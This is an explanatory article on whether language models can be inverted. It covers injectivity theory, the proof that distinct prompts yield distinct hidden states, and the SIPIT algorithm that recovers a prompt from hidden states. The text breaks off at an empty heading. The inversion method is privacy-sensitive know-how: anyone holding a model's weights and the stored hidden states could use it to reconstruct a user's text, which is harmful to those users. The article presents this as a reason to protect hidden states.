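# When a model's computation can be run backwards: unique inverses and ambiguous inversion in AI interpretability

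## Functions, converses and what it takes to invert a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, and much of its work runs backwards. A network computes many numbers from an input to produce an output. Researchers look at some of those numbers, or at the output, and try to work out what led to them. They may be looking for the input itself, such as a message that a user typed, or for a property of the input, a state the network was in, or the procedure the network follows. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe mechanistic interpretability, a prominent approach, as an attempt to reverse-engineer networks by extracting algorithms that people can understand. They then apply the statistical concept of identifiability, asking whether the evidence determines such an explanation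 uniquely, or uniquely except for some harmless difference such as the order in which its parts are listed.

We can identify a cause from its effect if the forward process always maps different causes to different effects. When several causes share an effect, the evidence can only narrow down the possible causes. Mathematics has exact terms for these cases, and they apply to a network because a network is also a function.

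### Functions and their converses

A function assigns to each element of one set, its domain, exactly one element of another, its target set. For example, squaring the integers −2, −1, 1 and 2 sends −2 and 2 to 4, and −1 and 1 to 1. The converse of a function pairs each output with every input that yields it, so here it sends 4 to both −2 and 2, and 1 to both −1 and 1. Every function has a converse, but this one is not a function because it gives two values for each input. Mathematicians call it multi-valued. The preimage of an element of the target set is the set of all inputs that the function sends to it. In this example, the preimage of 4 is {−2, 2} and the preimage of 3 is empty.

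A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Two inputs that do share an output form a collision. A function is surjective if some input reaches every element of the target set, and bijective if it is both injective and surjective. All of this depends on the two sets as much as on the formula, as squaring shows:

| Domain | Target set | Injective? | Surjective? |
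|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1, 4 | no | yes |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | yes | no |
| 1, 2 | 1, 4 | yes | yes, so bijective |

The same holds on the infinite sets. Squaring has collisions on all the integers and none on the positive ones.

On the outputs that occur, the converse of a function is itself a function exactly when the original is injective. The converse fails to be a function only if two different inputs give the same output, and an injective function has no such collisions.

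Recovering an input does not require surjectivity, because any output we are given was produced by some input. If squaring is applied only to 1 and 2, the outputs are 1 and 4, so nobody will need to find an input that produces 3. A recovery procedure only has to return x when it receives f(x), and it may return anything for values that are not outputs of f. Yet many textbooks reserve the word "invertible" for bijective functions, which causes confusion in writing about AI.

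Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, distinguishes three senses of "invertible". In the strict sense, an invertible model is a bijection. In a looser sense, a model is invertible on a finite collection of inputs if each input has its own output, which one can test by counting the distinct outputs. A more practical sense also requires that somebody can find the backward mapping with a feasible amount of computing, which Badger sets at around 24 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work. Badger holds that ordinary language models fail the strict test but that practically all of them pass the counting test. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states. The "hence" in their title is correct if "invertible" means that the prompt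 can be recovered from the internal state, but not if it means that the model is a bijection, because there are finitely many prompts of limited length and infinitely many vectors, most of which come from no prompt.

### Three rules

Restricting the allowed inputs can make a many-to-one function injective. Squaring, for example, maps 3 and −3 to the same number, but it is injective on the non-negative numbers. A function that is injective on a large set is also injective on every subset of it. The claim that a map is injective therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers. Even if two strings of gibberish map to the same output, it may still be possible to recover ordinary English inputs from their outputs.

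If a chain of steps is injective as a whole, its first step is injective. Call the first step f and everything after it g. If f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)), so x = x′ because the whole chain is injective. The later steps need not be injective, because g only has to avoid collisions among the values that f outputs. For example, suppose f leaves 1 and 2 unchanged and g squares any integer. The chain is injective on 1 and 2, even though g is not injective on the integers. A network can therefore contain many-to-one parts after its first step without losing information, although people often argue that a network with many-to-one parts must lose some.

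No later step can separate what an earlier step merged. If f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) for every g. (This is the contrapositive of the first-step rule.) A program that converts text to lower case turns "Polish" and "polish" into the same string, and nothing computed from that string alone can determine which was the input. A later step can produce a guess, possibly a good one, but it will be the same guess for both. The merging rule assumes that the later step receives only the merged value. If it also receives a copy of the original by another route, it can still distinguish the two inputs.

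### Existence, stability and cost

Running a computation backwards can go wrong even when no two inputs give the same output. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out conditions that a problem should meet before anyone trusts its solution. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) gives them in modern form: a solution exists, the data determine it unambiguously, and it depends continuously on the data, so that small changes in the data produce small changes in the solution. A problem is well-posed if it meets all three conditions and ill-posed otherwise.

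When we run a function backwards, existence means that at least one input produces the observed value, and uniqueness means that exactly one does. Existence can fail when a measurement error shifts an output to a value that no input produces.

A problem can have exactly one solution and still be unstable. Suppose x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ + 1.001x₂ = 2.001. The solution is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. Changing 2.001 to 2.002, a shift of about one part in two thousand, changes the solution to x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2. Someone whose instrument was off by that much would confidently report the wrong answer.

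Li measures this danger for linear equations with the condition number κ. The relative error in the solution is at most κ times the relative error in the data. For the pair above, κ is about 4,000. The problem is still well-posed in the strict sense, because errors in the solution vanish as errors in the data shrink to zero. But Li argues that errors in the data never get that small, and that a large enough κ makes a problem ill-posed for practical purposes.

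Restricting the inputs can make an inverse stable as well as unique. Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, call a problem conditionally well-posed if its solutions are stable once they are confined to a suitable set K and the noisy data stay among the outputs of K. A standard network trained to invert computes a continuous function of its data, so it must give nearly the same answer to nearly equal data. If nearly equal data can come from true solutions at least a distance E apart, the network will be wrong somewhere by at least E minus the larger of its training and validation errors. A bigger training set or another architecture cannot remove the problem. In their analysis, only a method that explicitly takes the size of the data errors into account can solve an ill-posed problem. This is a worst-case result, and a trained inverter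 may still do well on most data.

Stability is simpler when there are finitely many inputs, as with prompts of limited length. The outputs of an injective function are then separated by some minimum gap. If the measurement error is less than half that gap, an observer can always recover the right input by picking the one whose output is nearest the measurement.

Hadamard's conditions don't address how much computation it takes to find the input. Suppose a function sends every sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 to a different output. Each output comes from only one input, but there are about 10⁴⁷ candidates. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take more than 10²⁷ years, so a search is impractical unless the function has some structure that allows a shortcut. Cryptographers look for functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert for almost every output,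 and call them one-way functions.

An inverse can also be easy to find without being unique. If any member of the preimage is acceptable, collisions make the search easier. For example, if a function sends every input to the same output, every input is a correct answer.

### Ranking the candidates

When the converse is multi-valued, the function and the output narrow the input only to the preimage. Narrowing it further requires knowledge about the inputs. If some inputs are more common than others, one can rank the candidates by dividing each one's probability by the total probability of the preimage.

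In the earlier example, suppose the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 are equally likely. If squaring one of them gives 4, then −2 and 2 each have a probability of one half. Now suppose positive inputs are nine times as common as negative ones, so that 1 and 2 have probability 0.45 each and −1 and −2 have 0.05 each. Given the same output of 4, the probability that the input was 2 is now 90%. The preimage still contains both −2 and 2. Their ranking comes entirely from the prior probabilities, meaning those held before anyone saw the output, so a bad prior can lead to a confident wrong answer.

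Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), supplied the standard measure of the doubt that is left. The entropy H(X) of an uncertain quantity X is the average of −log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. It comes out in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y:

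H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

The sum runs over all pairs of an input x and an output y. With four equally likely inputs, H(X) is 2 bits. Knowing the square determines the input's magnitude but not its sign, so H(X|Y) is 1 bit. Under the lopsided prior, the sign is positive 90% of the time, and H(X|Y) drops to about 0.47 bits.

The remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), is zero exactly when no two inputs with non-zero probability produce the same output. This is the restriction rule applied to those inputs. Because H(X|Y) is an average over outputs, it can be small even when a few outputs are highly ambiguous.

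A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one, and different sequences of tokens can often spell the same text. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) counted 78 token sequences that spell "Hello, world" for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nearly all the probability that GPT-2 gives to these sequences falls on the one that the standard procedure for splitting text chooses, so the converse has 78 values but very little uncertainty remains about which sequence produced the text.

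### A language model as a chain

The first step of the chain is the tokenizer. Its encoder splits text into tokens, and its decoder turns tokens back into text. GPT-2's encoder turns "Hello, world" into three tokens, numbered 15496, 11 and 995.

*The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) calls a tokenizer exact if encoding a text and then decoding it always returns the original. The encoder of an exact tokenizer must be injective, because if two texts had the same encoding, the decoder could not return both. Some real tokenizers are not exact because they lower-case the text, strip its accents or replace every unfamiliar symbol with a single "unknown" token. Different texts can then have the same encoding, and the rest of the model cannot recover which one was entered.

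An encoder that never maps two inputs to the same output preserves even differences that a person would hardly notice. When Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening "In the kingdom of the blind, the", it assigned a probability of 0.98 to "one" as the next word. Adding a single space to the end of the opening lowered this probability to 0.0000005.

These two papers, which share several authors, define "bijective" differently. Gastaldi and colleagues call a tokenizer bijective if it is exact and its encoder is deterministic, which includes the byte-pair encoding that GPT-2 uses. Vieira and colleagues also require that every token sequence come back unchanged after decoding and re-encoding, and they write that byte-pair encoding is not bijective. Both claims are correct, because the first definition considers only the token sequences that the encoder produces, while the second considers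 all token sequences, including the 77 unused ways to spell "Hello, world".

The network takes the tokens from the tokenizer and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer updates the vector at each position, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one place while processing an input. A hidden state is a language model's activation at one layer and one token position. The last-token state is the hidden state at the final position of the prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it.

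Hidden states can stay distinct even though many operations inside a layer are many-to-one. One reason is that a transformer layer adds its results to the vector it received. If a layer computes g(x) from a state x, it passes on x + g(x). If g maps two different states, x and x′, to the same value, the sums x + g(x) and x′ + g(x′) still differ by exactly x − x′. Some other pair of states could still produce the same sum by coincidence, but not because g merged them.

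The other is the restriction rule. Badger observes that a map from whole sequences of vectors to a single vector of the same width is many-to-one. For continuous maps, this follows from a theorem of topology that no continuous map from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one is injective. The theorem applies to the space of all possible vector sequences. Actual prompts are isolated points in that space, so the theorem is compatible with each prompt having a different last-token state.

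The model uses the last-token state to compute logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 1, 2 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 3 and 4, because a constant added to every logit cancels out in the division. So the probabilities determine the logits only up to a shared constant, and this ambiguity is harmless for most purposes.

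Finally, a program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the text is complete and can be decoded. If the program always picks the most probable token, the next token is a function of the prompt, and that function is heavily many-to-one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts but only 50,000 possible next tokens, so some token must follow at least 50,000 different prompts.

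More often the program samples each token at random according to the probabilities. Gastaldi and colleagues treat such steps as stochastic maps, which assign each input a probability distribution over outputs. They extend the definition of injective to these maps by requiring that no output be possible under two different inputs. Sampling from a language model does not meet this requirement, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Any prompt could in principle lead to any text, so one sampled text cannot rule out any prompt with certainty. (Some systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, in which case a text can rule out prompts.) Two prompts can still give different distributions, so someone who collects many samples may be able to tell the prompts apart.

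### What to ask of each case

Whether a language model can be inverted therefore depends on which map is meant, which inputs are allowed and what the observer sees. The map could be, for instance, the tokenizer alone or the whole route from prompt to sampled text. The inputs could be all strings of tokens or only plausible English sentences. The observer might see the last-token state, the hidden states at every position, the full list of probabilities or a single reply. We can ask whether only one input fits what the observer sees, and how hard that input would be to find, only after specifying all three.

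An inversion problem must also specify what is to be recovered, which need not be the whole input. Squaring a number preserves its size but not its sign, so recovering only the size has a unique answer. In general, an output determines a property of the input exactly when that property is the same for every input that produces that output. If ten thousand prompts lead to the same output and all of them are in French, the output determines the prompt's language but not its wording.

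## Recovering a prompt from a language model's hidden states

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) and attention are two of the many-to-one operations inside a transformer. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by roughly their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by learned amounts. Subtracting the average turns both (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into (−1, 0, 1), so LayerNorm gives the same output for both. Attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, computes weighted averages, and many different sets of numbers have the same average. Yet different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states, according to a theorem that Nikolaou and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

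A toy model shows how both can be true. Its vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, with the values 1, 2 and 3. Its last-token state for a two-token prompt is a single number, the first token's value plus θ times the second's, where θ is the model's only parameter. If the values could be any real numbers, some prompts would share a state whatever θ was, because raising the first value by θ and lowering the second by 1 leaves the state unchanged. But the toy model has only nine two-token prompts, and two of them share a state only if θ is 0, ±½, ±1 or ±2. With θ = 0.3, for instance, all nine states differ, ranging from 1.3 for aa to 3.9 for cc.

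A θ picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of those seven values. A real transformer has billions of parameters and vastly more prompts, but the argument is much the same.

### The proof

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite. A model with parameters θ maps a prompt s to a last-token state r(s; θ). Suppose a developer draws the initial parameters at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and then trains the model for any finite number of gradient descent steps. Then, with probability one, r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ) differ for every pair of different prompts s and s′.

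Nikolaou and colleagues first show that the state is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and the exponential function are real-analytic, as are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer is built from these functions and operations. LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation, which can be zero, but in practice it includes a small positive constant that keeps the denominator above zero.

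Now take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Measure extends the idea of volume to any number of dimensions. A curve in a plane, for example, has measure zero because it has no area. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, is not real-analytic, and it is zero on half the number line without being zero everywhere.

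To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one parameter setting at which the two prompts get different states. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can set all the parameters inside the layers to zero, so that each layer passes on its input unchanged, and give the two final tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ in length, we can instead give their final positions different position vectors.

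Proving that two prompts produce different final states is harder when they have the same length and the same final token, as with "the cat sat" and "the dog sat". Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except one attention head in the first layer. They tune it so that the final position puts nearly all its attention weight on the first place where the prompts differ. They set the embedding of "cat" to a nonzero vector, which the head copies to the final position, and the embedding of "dog" to zero, so the two final states differ. The proof needs only one such parameter setting, so it doesn't matter that no trained model would look like this.

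Each pair of prompts therefore collides only on a set of parameters with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, and a finite union of measure-zero sets also has measure zero, so random initial parameters avoid all collisions with probability one. This last step fails for continuous inputs because they form uncountably many pairs, whose collision sets can together fill the whole parameter space. This happens in the toy model when the tokens can take any real values.

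That proves the result for an untrained model, but gradient descent changes the parameters during training and might move them onto a collision set. Suppose the toy model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is θ²/2. Its gradient is θ, so a step of size 1 takes θ to θ − θ = 0 from any starting point, and 0 is one of the colliding values. A step of size ½ halves θ, so it lands on a colliding value only if θ was exactly twice that value before the step, which again has probability zero.

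A gradient descent step on a transformer replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. The determinant of I − η∇²L(θ), where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volumes near θ. If the determinant is zero, the step flattens them. The determinant is also real-analytic, so finding one point where it isn't zero is again enough to show that it is nonzero almost everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues use the point where every parameter is zero. The determinant there is (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the width of the hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the distribution the model is supposed to predict. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any η between 0 and 1, which is why the proof limits the step size.

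Outside a set of measure zero, a training step is locally invertible, so it cannot collapse a region onto a collision set. The same reasoning applies to each later step, whichever batch of training data it uses. The argument requires a finite number of steps, because repeated halving in the toy model brings θ to 0 only in the limit.

### How far the theorem reaches

The assumption about analytic functions fits current practice. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up the activation functions (the non-linear functions applied inside each layer) of 18 well-known models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, and all were real-analytic. The proof does not cover ReLU, which older networks often used.

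One can also build a transformer that has collisions. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing in the model's computation. Giving two positions the same position vector can have a similar effect if someone also tunes the other weights to suppress the remaining information about position. Random initialization and ordinary training produce such coincidences with probability zero.

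The assumption about training is less realistic, because the proof covers plain gradient descent and developers of large models mostly use more elaborate optimizers such as Adam. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to any optimizer whose steps never send a region of positive volume to a set of measure zero. Adam qualifies if we treat the parameters as exact real numbers. The paper also proves the result separately for each layer, so with probability one the last-token states are distinct at every layer. The extended result doesn't cover hard gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are both common when training large models, so the theorem is an idealization for many real models. Nobody has proved that clipping can't create collisions, though nothing suggests that it does.

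*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends it from hidden states to the model's output distributions.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem sets no minimum distance between states. Two states that differed by only 10⁻³⁰⁰ would satisfy it, but a computer storing them in an ordinary number format could not tell them apart. The distances between states in real models have to be measured.

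### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code. They ran the prompts through models from several families and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. To count as a collision, two states had to agree in every coordinate to within about one part in 100,000. They found none in any model at any layer. For four of the models they give the smallest distance between any two states:

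| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The paper's plots use a collision threshold of 10⁻⁶, and even the smallest distance here is a thousand times that. The final-layer figures are somewhat uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives minimums of 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral without explaining the change, but both sets are far from zero.

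The distances grow with depth, which Nikolaou and colleagues take as a sign that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts. Von Strauss's measurements suggest that the distances grow because the vectors themselves get longer. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, the raw distances also grow with depth, but they stay roughly constant once divided by the typical vector length at each layer. The prompts in that study, drawn from 100,000 film reviews and web texts, also produced no collisions at full precision. Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and saw no drift in the rescaled distances during training, which fits the claim that training preserves injectivity.

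For both Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs were nearly identical snippets of Python code rather than prompts with similar meanings. Usually, one snippet had a few extra line breaks at the end.

Five billion pairs is a tiny share of all possible pairs, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched where collisions seemed most likely. They took the 10 prompts whose states lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the continuations of each prompt with one another. They found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B, and report comparing 343 billion pairs per model. That number fits Gemma, whose large vocabulary gives over 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give only about 1.26 billion pairs per prompt, or 12.6 billion in total.

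Another test used prompts that call for the same next word. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models all predicted "dog", but at the final layer the closest two hidden states were still 3.5 apart in Mistral, 6.2 in Llama and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini. So each of the 10,000 prompts had a different hidden state, even though the Wikipedia passage didn't change the predicted word.

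A search covers only the prompts that somebody tried, so it can't prove that a given model has no collisions. Together with the theorem, though, it makes a collision between two ordinary prompts at full precision very unlikely.

### Finding the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, for finding the one prompt that fits a set of hidden states. The user needs a copy of the model and the hidden states at every position of one layer. Recovering the prompt from the last token's state alone is a much harder search, and the researchers offer no efficient method for it.

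In a decoder-only model, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can work out the prompt from left to right, one token at a time. In the toy model with θ = 0.3, let the state at the first position be the value of the first token. Suppose someone has observed the states 1 and 1.6 and wants to recover the prompt.

1. Try each token in the first position. Token a gives a state of 1, which matches, so the first token is a.
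2. Keep a and try each token in the second position. The prompt aa gives 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, which doesn't match.
3. Next, ab gives 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6, which matches. The prompt is ab.

That took three trials. The worst case is six, because each of the two positions has three candidates. In general, a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size |V| takes at most T × |V| trials. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a 20-token prompt needs at most about a million trials, although there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. The search grows linearly with prompt length, rather than exponentially, because the state at every position is available.

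Injectivity means that different next tokens after the same beginning almost surely give different states, so only one candidate can match at each step and the algorithm never has to revise an earlier choice. In practice, SIPIT accepts a candidate if its state falls within a small tolerance of the observed one.

A million trials is still slow, so SIPIT tries likely candidates first. It starts with a vector standing in for the unknown token's embedding and computes the state it would produce. It then uses the gradient to shift the vector so that this state moves closer to the observed one, and tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the shifted vector. If that token fails, SIPIT shifts the vector again. Because it never tries a token twice at the same position, poor guidance from the gradient can slow the search but can't stop it from finding the right token.

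Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT with GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random strings of tokens. SIPIT recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds. An adapted version of HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts, recovered none of the prompts after more than 6,000 seconds on average.

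The guidance helps just as much with larger vocabularies. On average, SIPIT tried about 67 of Mistral's 32,000 tokens at each position (0.21%) and about 280 of Llama's roughly 128,000 (0.22%). It recovered the prompts exactly for both models.

A further experiment tested SIPIT on GPT-2 with 50 prompts from web text like GPT-2's training data, 50 from Wikipedia and 50 random strings, all 100 tokens long. SIPIT again recovered every prompt exactly. Random strings were the fastest, at 107 seconds on average, against 129 for Wikipedia and 146 for the web text. SIPIT doesn't depend on how likely a prompt is, because only one prompt matches the hidden states, whereas a method that relied on guessing plausible English would do worst on random strings.

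### When the search fails

Other methods fail on the same problem, and their failures can be mistaken for evidence of ambiguity. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studied a different gradient-based search on GPT-2 Small. Like SIPIT, the search works from left to right and moves a stand-in vector toward the unknown token's embedding. But SIPIT tests an actual token after every move, while this search moves the vector for up to K steps before testing any. It then tests the C tokens with the nearest embeddings and accepts the first one that reproduces the observed state. If none does, it uses the nearest token and continues, and that mistake corrupts everything after it.

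With K = 1,000 steps and a shortlist of C = 2,000, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With K = 2,000 and C = 10,000, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the longer shortlist for the improvement, but they also doubled the number of steps. In another of their experiments, the method recovered about 84% of prompts with 2,000 steps and a shortlist of 2,000. This suggests that the extra steps account for about half of the gain, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

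How much of the improvement came from more steps and how much from a longer shortlist hardly matters for uniqueness. Both improve the search, but neither adds information to the hidden states. If the hidden states had fit more than one prompt, no amount of searching would have identified the right one.

Słowikowski and Majewski also provide more direct evidence by running SIPIT on 100 of the prompts. SIPIT recovered all of them, taking 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method recovered 73% with the first setting and 96% with the second, and took 18 or 31 seconds per token. So the hidden states did determine the prompts on which the slower method failed.

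They also measured how well each recovered prompt reproduced the observed states. For correct prompts, the accumulated error stayed around 10⁻¹¹. For incorrect prompts, it jumped at the first wrong token and ended up about ten orders of magnitude higher. If the failures had come from collisions, the wrong prompts would have reproduced the states as well as the correct ones. An attacker can therefore use this error to check whether a recovery has worked without seeing the original text.

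Most of the mistakes involved very common tokens. Of 542 errors, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, and "the", "and", "of" and the comma were among the worst. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to GPT-2's embeddings for common words being close together. A stand-in vector that stops slightly short of its target can easily end up nearer to a neighboring embedding. Names, digits and technical terms have embeddings that are farther apart, and the method recovers them much more reliably. The errors therefore do little to protect privacy, since they are mostly on words that nobody needs to keep secret.

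Both teams conclude that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states should protect them as carefully as the text. Their experiments support this when an attacker has the model's weights and the full set of states.

### What a failed probe can show

To test whether an activation contains some piece of information, such as the language of the prompt or the sentiment of a review, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activation. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe's failure does not show that the model has thrown the information away. If a probe fails, they write, "it is not because the information is missing".

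If the last-token state determines the prompt, it also determines every property of the prompt, so a probe for one of those properties cannot fail because the information is missing. This does not hold for every activation. The state at the third position of a ten-token prompt contains nothing about the seven tokens that follow, so a probe for one of those tokens can fail because the information is missing. Even for the last-token state, the argument does not cover facts that the prompt leaves open, such as the age of a user who never mentions it.

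But the argument applies so broadly that it gives little information about any particular model. Suppose a prompt contains the product of two 300-digit prime numbers. The prompt determines the two primes, and therefore so does the last-token state, but nobody would expect a probe to find them or the model to use them. In this sense the state contains every property of the prompt, just as the raw text does, including properties that play no part in the model's behavior. The same is true of a randomly initialized model, since the theorem holds before training as well as after.

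Researchers usually want to know whether the information is in a form that the rest of the model can use, and a failed probe does give some evidence about that. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, using learned weights. It fails if no such sum separates the cases or if it had too few examples to learn from. Later layers can also do only a limited amount of computation to extract a property, so a property that is hard for a probe to read may be hard for them too, although they can compute things that a linear probe cannot.

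Successful probes need similar caution, because a property can be easy to read from the activations without affecting what the model does. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using OLMo 3, a language model whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to its hidden states throughout one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered. On the same trials, they used a linear probe to try to identify the sentence from the hidden state at the final position.

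Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among nine sentences. A simple classifier could therefore read the location of the change from the early model, even though the model's answers did not reflect it. The early model may not have learned to handle the question yet. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

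The probe had some success even when the network had random weights, reaching 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. In a separate experiment with no question in the prompt, Rubin and colleagues altered one sentence in three other untrained networks and read the state at a later position. The probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% when nothing was altered. The architecture alone carries some of the information forward, so a successful probe does not show that the model learned to represent what the probe finds.

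These experiments alter the hidden states directly, so the theorem about prompts does not apply to them. They still show that a model may make little or no use of a property that can be decoded from its hidden states. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the part of the state that represents it and see whether the output changes accordingly. Rubin and colleagues did not establish such a link, and they do not claim that the finished model, though it answers correctly, relies on the features their probe detected.

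## How rounding, prompt length and partial access limit that recovery

The theorem that different prompts almost surely get different last-token states assumes that parameters and states are real numbers. A computer stores each of these numbers in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32 and sometimes as few as 4. Under the theorem, collisions (different prompts getting the same state) occur only on a set of parameters with measure zero. A computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, and any finite set also has measure zero, so the theorem would still be true even if every model that fits on a computer had collisions.

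The toy model of the previous section, whose state is the first token's value plus θ times the second's, has collisions only if θ is 0, ±½, ±1 or ±2. Suppose a computer stores θ to one decimal place and picks it at random between −2 and 2. Seven of the 41 possible values cause collisions, so the chance of picking one is 17%. With four decimal places, the chance is 7 in 40,001, or about 0.02%. A finer grid lowers this chance but never makes it zero.

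Evidence about actual models therefore has to come from tests. Von Strauss ran the LLaMA-3 and Qwen models in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and counted two states as colliding if they matched in every bit. The study found no collisions, so the states were distinct as stored, but this result covers only the prompts tested.

### Counting prompts and states

Counting alone proves that some different prompts must share a last-token state. Llama-3.1-8B's last-token state has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2^65,536 possible states. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 16.97 bits (log₂ 128,000). At a length of about 3,863 tokens (65,536 / 16.97), there are more possible prompts than possible states, so at least two prompts must share one. At 100,000 tokens, there are on average more than 2^1,600,000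 prompts for every possible state.

This argument fails if an observer has the states at all positions. Each extra token then adds about 17 bits to recover but also 65,536 bits of observed state, so the possible prompts never outnumber the possible observations.

The forced collisions also don't have to involve anything a person would write. Nearly all sequences of 3,863 tokens are gibberish. If a token of ordinary text carried 4 bits of information given the tokens before it, ordinary prompts would not outnumber the states until they were about 16,000 tokens long. Even then, people will only ever type a tiny fraction of those prompts. If the states of a trillion trillion prompts (about 2^80) were scattered at random over all the possible values, the chance of even one collision would be less than 1 in 2^65,000.

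Similar prompts tend to have similar states rather than randomly scattered ones. Whether rounding merges two states depends on how far apart they are.

### Margins and rounding

The separation margin of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between the states of any two of them. Errors smaller than half the margin leave all the states distinct. Von Strauss proves that this is the exact limit, because larger errors could make the two closest states identical. In the toy model with θ = 0.3, the margin is 0.3. Rounding the states to whole numbers turns 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3 into 2, so the prompts ab, ac and ba end up with the same state.

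SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time, needs a weaker condition. Once it has the correct beginning, it only has to distinguish the states that different next tokens would produce. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers the whole prompt if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between those states. Unrelated prompts with nearly equal states do not interfere with the search.

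Rounding is one source of error, and its size is easy to bound. Rounding to a grid with steps of size δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and therefore moves a vector of d coordinates by at most √d · δ/2. This is less than half the margin m whenever

δ < m/√d

With 4,096 coordinates, rounding is sure to keep two states distinct if the step is smaller than 1/64 of the distance between them. The closest pair of final-layer states that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620 apart, so any step below about 0.0097 would keep all the states in that sample distinct. A larger step might also work, because this limit allows for the worst case, in which rounding moves every coordinate as far as possible and pushes the two states towards each other.

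### Rounding the weights or the states

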